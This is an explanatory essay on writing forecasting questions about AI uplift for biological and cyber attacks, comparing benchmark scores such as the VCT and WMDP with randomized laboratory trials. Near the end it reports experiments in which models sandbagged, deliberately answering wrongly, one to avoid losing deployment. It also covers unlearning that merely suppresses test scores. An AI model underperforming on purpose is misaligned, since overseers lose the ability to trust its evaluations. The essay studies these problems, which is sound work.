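# Knowledge tests and completed attack steps as criteria for AI uplift

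## What a question about AI uplift asks and how it is settled

AI uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do with AI, compared with what they could do using other resources such as the internet. Researchers, governments and AI companies mostly use the term for attacks. They want to know whether AI could help someone who would otherwise be unable to make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network, to do so. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that kind of help.

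Forecasters ask the same thing about models that do not exist yet. To score their answers, someone has to specify in advance an observable event that will count as uplift. The event can be a test result, such as a model's score on questions about failed virology experiments, or it can be completing the steps of an attack or harmless equivalents of them. Test results arrive quickly and leave little room for dispute. Completed steps are much closer to what people fear, but the studies that could show them are slow and expensive.

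### Uplift as a comparison

Suppose 200 beginners attempt a laboratory task, half with AI and half with only the internet. If 30 of the 100 with AI finish and 20 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. More generally, if p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ is the rate without it, uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀. Both measures depend on both rates, so a claim about uplift is incomplete if it omits the success rate without AI.

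The two groups also have to contain the same kind of people. If the AI group had more biology graduates, their training might explain the gap in results. The standard remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI and compares the results.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute ties the term to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The paper also criticises the term for presupposing an improvement, since AI may have no effect on people's performance or may worsen it. A well-written question therefore allows for a zero or negative result.

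A model's test score therefore does not by itself show uplift, because it includes no comparison with people working without AI. A user might have found the same answers with a search engine, or might not know what to ask the model or which of two confident answers to trust. The user may also be held back by something other than a lack of knowledge. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that in biology the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill. They reserve the term "real uplift" for cases where AI raises someone's practical ability in a laboratory, as distinct from what they know or can write down.

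A test score is a knowledge proxy, meaning that it measures what a model or its user can answer or write and is used in place of a measure of what an attacker can do. Ho and Berg think that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a good score is highly ambiguous. A question that resolves on a test score is therefore more informative when the score stays low.

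### Questions, criteria and resolvers

A forecasting question describes a possible future event precisely enough that people can give it a probability and somebody can later judge whether it happened. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it ends as yes or no, and the resolver is the person or body that applies them. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. The platform likens the criteria to a legal contract, which forecasters agree to by taking part and the resolver follows as written wherever possible. A question can also end as "ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or as "annulled", when one of its assumptions fails, and in either case nobody receives a score.

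Good criteria must first be clear. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event took place, a test they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will AI give terrorists significant uplift by 2028?" fails this test because even a clairvoyant who could see every laboratory in the world in 2028 would have to ask what "significant" means and what the uplift is compared with.

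The event must also be observable by the deadline, so someone has to publish it where the resolver can find it. Metaculus asks question writers to name a source, check that it will still exist when the question resolves, and say what happens if it does not. It also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This limit is a real obstacle for questions that depend on a disputed laboratory result rather than a published score.

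The event also has to be relevant, meaning that it tracks the thing people care about. None of the nine rules that Metaculus gives for writing criteria covers relevance, which often conflicts with the other two requirements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve fast and cleanly tend to have a debatable connection with the large risk, while questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. Tetlock had said earlier, in a class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), that a question has to be "micro" to be resolved rigorously. A common solution is to pick a part that stands for the whole, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes this advice in its instructions to AI agents that write questions. The solution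 works only as well as the part represents the whole, which is what people dispute about AI uplift.

### Two sample questions

Both questions below are invented, and their numbers are illustrative. The first refers to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions by the non-profit SecureBio on troubleshooting virology experiments. The second refers to a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle chemicals and biological material rather than work on a computer.

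> *Invented question A.* Will an AI model score 90% or more on the VCT before 31 December 2027?
>
> The question resolves Yes if SecureBio or the model's developer publishes such a score, on all 322 questions, for a model that the public can use. The model must answer without human help. If the two publish different figures, SecureBio's counts. If SecureBio withdraws the test, the resolver annuls the question.

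> *Invented question B.* Will a randomized trial published before 31 December 2028 show that AI helps novices complete a full laboratory sequence? This resolves Yes if a trial meets all of these conditions. It enrols at least 200 adults with no wet-lab experience. It randomly assigns them to use either the internet plus an AI model released after 1 January 2027, or the internet with AI tools blocked. Each participant has eight weeks to complete a fixed series of harmless tasks, which independent biosecurity experts chose because they require the same skills as making a known pathogen. The share of people who complete every task, in order and without help from staff, is at least 10 percentage points higher in the AI group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If nobody publishes such a trial in time, the question resolves No.

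Question A is easy to settle because the resolver only has to read one number in one document. But it doesn't involve an attacker, and it could resolve Yes even if no novice gains anything. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its writer had in mind. For example, Question A could resolve Yes because a developer trained its model on leaked test items.

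Question B is much closer to the concern because it compares people with other people and requires finished work. It is also harder to write. Under its last sentence, the question resolves No both if AI did not help and if nobody ran the study, so a forecaster has to estimate research budgets as well as the effect of AI. Annulling the question when there is no study would avoid this, but the question might then never be answered. The 10-point threshold is also a problem. If 2 in 100 novices finish unaided and 6 in 100 finish with AI, the success rate triples but the question still resolves No. A ratio would count that case but can fail when the baseline is high. Ho and Berg point to a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic's threshold was five times an internet baseline of 25%, or 125%, and the published description did not state whether scores could exceed 100%.

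Forecasters have answered both types of question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked experts how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. Karger and colleagues would want both types in one portfolio, to balance questions that are more rigorous with questions that are more relevant.

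### From written tests to real attacks

Several criteria fall between a test score and an attack. A surrogate task is a harmless task chosen because it needs the same skills as a dangerous one. An end-to-end criterion requires completing a whole sequence of attack steps, or a harmless equivalent. The table orders criteria from the weakest link with real harm to the strongest.

| Criterion | What must happen for a Yes | Evidence that feeds it | What still separates it from harm |
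|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | A model, or a person using one, reaches a set score | Benchmark results in papers and developers' model reports | Anyone acting on the answers |
| Graded plan | People with AI write better plans than people without it | Trials on paper, with graders and a scoring guide | Whether the plan works and its author could carry it out |
| Laboratory or cyber-range task | Someone completes one practical step | Short laboratory trials; runs on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks | All the other steps, and joining them up |
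| Full surrogate sequence | Someone completes every step of a harmless equivalent | Long laboratory trials; complete intrusions on a cyber range | Real materials, real defenders, the wish to do harm |
| Real attack | An attack takes place and investigators find that AI had a part in it | Incident reports, court records, disclosures by companies and governments | Nothing |

The first two rows are knowledge proxies and the last two are end-to-end criteria. The middle row is practical work, but a person who can do one step may be unable to do the next. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe interviews with people who had run uplift studies. Several of them said it is hard for one study to both follow a threat from end to end and look at particular steps in depth.

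The top of the table has the most evidence. When Ho and Berg reviewed developers' reports in mid-2025, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The bottom of the table had no evidence for biology. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the absence of any real AI-enabled biological attack as one reason informed people still disagree about the danger.

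Evidence more closely linked to harm is not necessarily better evidence of uplift. A real attack has no comparison group, so investigators may recover every message between an attacker and a chatbot and still not know whether the attacker would have succeeded without the chatbot. A trial with surrogate tasks can establish this, though only for its own participants and tasks. The fourth row may therefore be the best place to look for uplift in the strict sense, even though it involves no actual harm.

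How much such a trial can show depends on the surrogate. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first, including when a beginner makes a mistake. The task should also be so hard that almost nobody completes it without AI, since uplift can't appear if most of the control group can finish. It should represent something a plausible attacker would need to do, and its outcome should be measured rather than based on an observer's impression. Their remaining requirement is that participants can attempt each segment even after failing the previous one. This helps show where AI is useful but fits poorly with an end-to-end criterion, so a study that follows it has to separately count the people who completed every segment unaided.

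### What every question has to fix

Whatever the criterion, the meaning of a Yes depends on the attacker, the comparison group, the model version, the task and the deadline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence for reporting a trial, with blanks for nearly the same details: the people and task, the type of AI access, the outcome and how it changed, the comparison, and the period. According to the guidelines, a claim that does not fit the template is probably an overreach. The template can also be used to check a forecasting question. Question A, for example, does not specify the people or the comparison.

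Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is hard to define without first describing the attacker. For a lone, unskilled person with poor equipment, finishing the procedure may be the right measure. For someone who wants to poison particular people, the amount of a harmless stand-in product that participants make would be a better measure. Researchers also cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to decide which of terrorists' traits matter and find volunteers who share them.

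The comparison group is not simple to set up, because internet search results now include AI summaries and participants may use a chatbot at home. The control condition has to exclude the summaries deliberately, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the Active Site trial did this with firewalls. McCaslin and colleagues mention another approach, in which the control group gets online resources at the level of 2023. The same model can show different uplift against these two baselines.

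Besides naming the model, the question should state which extra tools it has and whether the commercial product's refusals and filters are active, because these can lower what users achieve. It should also define where the task starts and ends, including whether participants receive a protocol or have to find one, whether equipment is provided, and what counts as help. Ho and Berg note that a laboratory study can overstate uplift if it supplies infrastructure that a real attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if it stops long before a determined person would.

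The deadline covers both the time participants have for the task and the date by which the result must be public. Both affect the choice of model. In the Active Site trial, participants had eight weeks with models from mid-2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. If a question about "current AI" is resolved by such a trial, the answer will be about models that developers have since replaced, unless the question specifies the earliest model release date that counts.

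## Written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting

Written tests mostly avoid that delay. A developer can run one on a new model before release and publish the score the same day, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a 2025 review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that three public tests came up most often in developers' reports on biological risk: WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT. The three tests differ in how closely their questions resemble real laboratory problems and in how answers are scored.

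### From textbook facts to failed experiments

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) most resembles a school exam. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Academics and consultants identified ways a model might help an attacker and based the questions on those scenarios. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers removed sensitive and export-controlled material and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Researchers now use a smaller set of 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP's creators also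 wanted it for research on forgetting, which Ho and Berg suggest may be why many of its questions read like a science quiz.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to test whether AI can be a useful assistant in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating biological sequences. The part closest to troubleshooting is ProtocolQA, whose writers inserted an error into each of several published laboratory protocols, described the result of following the faulty version and asked how to fix the protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble people's real mistakes. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what the test measures.

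SecureBio designed the VCT around problems that a web search does not solve. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question double-blind, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

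Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two tests because it targets tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice or from each other.

### Experts and models on the VCT

The human baseline comes from 36 virologists, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each expert answered only part of the test, which SecureBio matched to their declared specialities. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%.

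Experts scored only 22.1% on questions in their own fields, which was lower than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio's explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models may be better at it because they were trained on writing from across the field. If SecureBio is right, the score partly reflects disagreement among experts and doesn't measure how often virologists solve problems at the bench.

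In spring 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared it with each expert on that expert's own questions, and it outscored 94% of the experts. Scores have since risen steadily. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert on the panel, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next OpenAI model. In September OpenAI itself reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, 12 points above o3's score about 17 months earlier.

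In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55% to 61%, although the highest score SecureBio had measured a month earlier was 52.0%. The article does not name the models or describe how the test was run. A question with a threshold of 55% would have had two defensible answers that month unless its criteria specified which source to use.

### Marking and refusals

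The same VCT question can appear in several formats. SecureBio recommends one that shows the respondent four to ten statements and gives credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of getting credit with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

Suppose a question has six statements, three of them true, and a virologist picks two of the true ones and nothing else. She has judged five of the six statements correctly, so she would score 83% with partial credit but zero under all-or-nothing marking. Zhang and colleagues also report a less strict measure called edit distance, which counts how many selections someone would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Her edit distance would be 1.

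All-or-nothing marking also widens the gap between respondents. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of earning the mark on a question with *k* statements is *q* to the power *k*. With six statements per question, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.78 and Astra's 55.78% to about 0.91. In this example, a difference of 13 percentage points per statement becomes 34 points per question. These values are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and errors are rarely independent.

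Format affects scores at least as much on ProtocolQA. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports 78% for o3, against an expert average of 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions to require short written answers, and Astra, a much newer model, scored 41.36% on that version. A question about "the ProtocolQA score" could resolve either way if it doesn't specify the version.

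Refusals are another complication, because developers train models to decline some questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI therefore publishes both a plain score and an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer. It ran four tests to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats:

| Test | Questions and format | OpenAI's expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
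|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322, select every true statement | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108, short answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, choose one of four answers | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answers | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

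The outcome on the third test depends on how refusals are counted, since Astra is well below the threshold under one method and well above it under the other. SecureBio handles refusals differently and also scores a model on only the questions it answered. That method would give Astra about 60.2% on VCT, assuming that OpenAI's plain score counts each refusal as a failure. A question that required 60% would then resolve No on the plain score and Yes with either correction for refusals.

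### One score under three wordings

Astra's 55.78% on the VCT can serve as an example of how much depends on the human comparison.

The criterion "above the average expert" resolves Yes by almost 34 points, but it is too easy to make a useful forecasting question. SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. SecureBio published the test more than a year later, so a model had already passed this threshold before anyone could have written a question about it.

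"Above the 80th percentile of experts" also resolves Yes, because OpenAI puts that level at 31%. OpenAI rounded up the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile, and it compares this figure with the model's score on the whole test. SecureBio instead compares the model with each expert on the questions that the expert answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test, above the 30.8%, but SecureBio placed it at only the 75th percentile. "Above the 78th percentile" would therefore have resolved Yes for that model by OpenAI's method and No by SecureBio's. The choice of method hardly matters for Astra because its lead is so large, but it will matter for any model near the threshold.

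We can't tell from the published scores whether a model is "above the best of five expert teams", because SecureBio's experts worked alone and weren't allowed to ask colleagues. Hindustan Times describes the latest models as "on a par" with teams of top virologists but gives no team's score. To apply the criterion, someone would have to recruit the teams and decide how large they should be, how long they get and whether they take the whole test. In a hypothetical case where the five teams scored 38%, 43%, 47%, 52% and 58%, Astra would fail on its plain score but pass if refusals were counted as correct.

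This wording is demanding mainly because it involves teamwork. The best of five people drawn at random from a large group scores, on average, at about the 83rd percentile, which is close to the level OpenAI already uses. But a team can do much better than its members if they correct each other's mistakes, which is especially likely on a test whose answer key is itself a consensus. The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* therefore considered a much higher bar, AI that matched a top team, than the 22.1% average.

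### How few people separate two percentiles

In a panel of 36, each expert accounts for 2.8 percentile points. The published 75th, 81st, 89th and 94th percentiles correspond to 27, 29, 32 and 34 of the 36 experts. A model at the 94th percentile therefore ranks above only two more virologists than a model at the 89th.

AI Frontiers put o3 at the 95th percentile, and SecureBio put it at the 94th. Beating 34 experts gives 94.4% and beating 35 gives 97.2%, so no number of experts gives exactly 95%. A question with a threshold at the 95th percentile would have resolved Yes on AI Frontiers' figure and No on SecureBio's.

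A small panel also gives only a rough estimate of how a model compares with the whole profession. Even if the 36 were a random sample of virologists, a model that beat 34 of them could plausibly be better than 82% to 98% of all virologists (a 95% confidence interval). Beating all 36 would support the claim that a model is better than roughly 92% of virologists, so this panel can't establish that a model has reached the 99th percentile. The panels behind OpenAI's other thresholds are smaller. Each of the 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench accounts for more than eight percentile points.

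The number of questions each expert answered matters too. On World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field. SecureBio still reported the model at the 100th percentile. That seems reasonable, but a resolver who had to apply the words "above every expert" literally might have decided otherwise. Criteria that use percentiles should state a minimum number of answers per expert.

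### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between models. Most of the public biology tests became saturated within about two years. Ho and Berg plotted the results and found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them by mid-2025, with close to full marks on most tests. On WMDP, AI Frontiers reports about 87% for OpenAI's o1 against 60% for experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores for two open models, 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The margins are nearly two points either way, so these scores don't show which model knows more. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

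Whether the VCT is saturated depends on how saturation is defined. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because its model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then 43.8% and flaws in the questions could hardly account for the remaining errors. In the 2026 results, several models beat everyone on the expert panel, so comparison with the panel is no longer informative, but the raw score still distinguishes models that score 52%, 54% and 56%.

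Nobody knows how high the raw score can go. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". If some of the key is wrong or disputed, even a perfect virologist would score below 100%. The invented Question A, which requires 90% on the VCT, could then resolve No every year because of the answer key, however capable the models become.

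AI developers may also stop reporting results on a test once it saturates, which leaves forecasting questions about it without a source. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table, including TroubleshootingBench, where Astra's plain score is still under 50%. A forecaster with an open question on either test has to consider whether OpenAI will keep publishing results.

### What a low score and a high score are worth

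Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring and a high score ambiguous. Li and colleagues gave the reason for WMDP when they released the test. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, while one that scores high has the knowledge but may be unable to combine it into the sequence of steps that makes a weapon.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model would not help novices than a high score is that it would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices real help, and that 95% of models that would help get a high score, as do 60% of those that would not. By Bayes' rule, a high score raises the probability from 20% to 28%, and a low score cuts it to 3%. If the test becomes saturated, so that 90% of the unhelpful models also get a high score, a high score raises the probability only to 21%.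 A low score on a saturated test can still be reassuring, but models rarely get one.

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability. Astra's 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test is less reassuring once its refusals are taken into account. OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could improve them. A set of tests can give mixed results. Astra missed the threshold on open-ended ProtocolQA but passed the other three tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat it as able to help novices.

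High scores also differ in how ambiguous they are. Ho and Berg give more weight to the VCT because it is difficult and aims to test tacit knowledge, though they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this type. An AI Frontiers article by people involved in the test goes much further and treats VCT performance as a reasonable proxy for useful virological skill. It argues that only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot, so the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

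That argument assumes that a model's skill passes to its user, which the VCT does not test. Cai pointed out that it measures only single-turn conversations, in which the model gets a complete description of the problem and answers once. An expert wrote that description and knew which details mattered. SecureBio acknowledges the objection that a novice could not ask such a question, and replies that tutorials, manuals and AI itself can bring a beginner to the point where expert help is needed. This is plausible, but the available evidence suggests that novices fail to use much of a model's skill. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 27.7% on the VCT with access to o3 and several other models, while o3 alone scored 43.8%. Test scores therefore seem far too weak to support the estimate of "orders of magnitude".

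### Why tests remain useful

Tests are cheap to reuse and quick to run, which gives forecasters practical advantages that no other kind of evidence on uplift offers. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, but anyone can now run it on a new model for little more than the price of the computing. During eight days of access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests, two sets of longer tasks and about 22 hours of expert conversations with the model.

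Tests are also easy to repeat. SecureBio ran the VCT on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a margin of 0.3 points, which presumably covers only the variation between runs. That margin is the relevant one for the model's score on these 322 items. An estimate of how the model would do on virology problems in general has to treat the items as a sample, which raises the margin to about 5.5 points. A two-point lead on the VCT can therefore show that one model scores higher on these items without showing that it is better at virology in general.

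Ho and Berg value these tests mainly because they are the only evaluations whose scores are easy to compare across companies and over time. Developers' private tests rarely allow this because companies seldom run them on each other's models. TakeOverBench tracks the VCT because the major AI companies share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with identical settings. A resolver can look up the answer there in a few minutes, well within Metaculus's limit.

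Test scores work best in questions about the pace of AI progress, or about when a model stops being clearly safe. Question A could serve that purpose if it specified the select-every-true-statement format and how to count refusals, and if it relied on SecureBio's dashboard rather than on whichever figure appears first. A threshold of 70% would also be better than 90%, because it is still well above any score published so far and is less likely to exceed the highest score the answer key allows.

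## How a test score loses its meaning once questions depend on it

A 70% threshold on the VCT works best while nobody has anything to gain from the result. If crossing it obliges a developer to add expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to keep the score down, and a score of 68% becomes less reliable evidence of what the model can do. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

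### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that relying on a proxy, such as a test score, can make it stop reflecting what it is meant to measure.

The regressional effect can occur without bad intentions. A score reflects both ability and error, so picking out the highest scores also picks out large errors. Suppose ten models would each score 67% under ideal conditions, and differences in prompts and settings shift each published score at random, with a standard deviation of two points. Each model then has a 7% chance of reaching 70%, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the ten will. A question about whether "any model" will reach 70% is therefore much more likely to resolve yes than one about a named model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI agents, calls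 this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because you can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. A forecaster can make that adjustment, but whoever resolves the question has to use the published score.

Errors that are usually small but occasionally huge make this worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows in a simple model that if extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores go with less of what people want. The result doesn't carry over exactly because test scores can't exceed 100%. Still, a leaked answer key is roughly this kind of error, since it has no effect on most models' scores but could put one model at the top of the ranking.

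The extremal effect appears when scores move outside the range where anyone has checked what they mean. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Nobody has observed how much a novice gains from a model that scores 90% on the VCT, because no published score comes close.

The causal effect occurs when someone changes a score without changing the underlying ability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, which makes their results on one test a worse predictor of their results on another. A developer that drilled its model on multiple-choice biology questions would make its WMDP score less predictive in the same way.

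The adversarial effect involves a second party who knows which measure the rule-maker uses and has different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, because a developer that wants a particular score would get it through one of the other three mechanisms. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the pressure pushes the score up or down.

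### Pressures that raise scores

Leaked questions raise a score without making a model more dangerous. Astra scored 55.78% on the VCT. If an equally able model had memorised the answers to a randomly chosen third of the test, it would score just over 70%, and a question with a 70% threshold would resolve Yes. Training on similar items has the same effect, but weaker. McCaslin and colleagues mention that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model on a general benchmark to find one that fits it, and worry that the practice could spread to safety tests.

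Models can also score well because they are good at taking tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They also showed three models the answer options without the questions, and the models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 items (31.81%). A model that got those 405 right and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 49%. Some of the 405 may still reflect knowledge of biology, since a false option can look wrong to someone who knows the subject. Even so, the difference between 30% and 50% on WMDP is weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

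### Pressures that lower scores

Pressure that lowers scores does more damage than pressure that raises them, because a low score is more informative than a high one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a low score reduced the estimated chance that a new model would help novices from 20% to 3%. Suppose refusals or other measures now turn a third of the high scores into low ones, for helpful and unhelpful models alike, without changing the danger. A low score then reduces the estimate only to 13%.

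The effect of refusals is easy to see in published results, as with Astra's 63% or 90% on the tacit-knowledge test. The effect of filtering training data is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology and trained models from scratch on what remained. The models knew less and scored low on WMDP. But when the researchers supplied a paper's abstract with each of 1,000 new questions, the filtered models answered well. A low score can therefore understate what such a model would do with a search tool. The researchers add that a user who can search for the text may not need the model, so the uplift could still be small.

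Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to measure unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Their unlearning method, CUT, reduced the biology score of the open model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. They had also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and scores on these fell by a similar amount. CUT's training texts did not include the test questions, but they did include the papers on which the biology questions were based.

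The private questions make it unlikely that CUT only suppressed particular items, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone, since the same project produced both sets. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined RMU, the main baseline method in the WMDP paper, which lowers Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%. They took questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the treated model still did well, and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The correct answer was still there, and the untreated model generally did slightly better than before, but the treated model's accuracy fell by 28%. It seems to have learned to fail when certain words appear, which lowers a WMDP score whether or not the model has forgotten anything.

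Thaker and colleagues then got almost the same biology score as RMU without changing the model. They trained a filter on half of the questions to recognise hazardous ones, and on the other half the score fell to 31.7%. The filter did less well on cybersecurity, where the score was 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. Another team's filter, ECO, appeared to separate WMDP questions from harmless ones perfectly because it detected a phrase that the testing software puts before each question. When Thaker and colleagues removed the phrase, ECO's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance.

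A model could also forget everything it was meant to forget and still score well. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts that unlearning is meant to remove for keywords from WMDP's correct answers. The texts contained at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that lowers the cybersecurity score to 25% has therefore probably suppressed more than the knowledge in those texts. The WMDP paper warned that relying on its test alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but researchers still use the test as a direct measure of forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cybersecurity accuracies into one "Forget Acc" figure.

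A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study manipulation by the model itself because its models were too weak for that, and warned that this could change. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two later experiments. In one, a model was instructed to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer. In the other, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics was told it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It performed worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

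In both experiments, the prompt gave the model a reason to score low. The results show that models can sandbag, but not whether any model does so on a biology test without such a prompt. However, a developer that wanted a low score could write one itself.

### Who has a stake in the result

Developers have the most to gain or lose. Ho and Berg note that a worrying result brings extra safety work, which gives companies an incentive to test too little or under-report the results. McCaslin and colleagues add that some developers report only results obtained with safeguards on, and they cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning. More reassuringly, Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions without firm proof of danger, though they did so under voluntary policies. The temptation to avoid a worrying result would be greater if a law attached burdensome duties to a score.

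The people who write a test have a stake too, since their reputation and funding may depend on others using it. They also control the answer key and can withdraw the test. Li and colleagues introduced WMDP and the unlearning method that did best on it in the same paper. This is normal in machine learning, but it gives question writers a reason to specify a fixed version of the test and to prefer scores from people who didn't create it.

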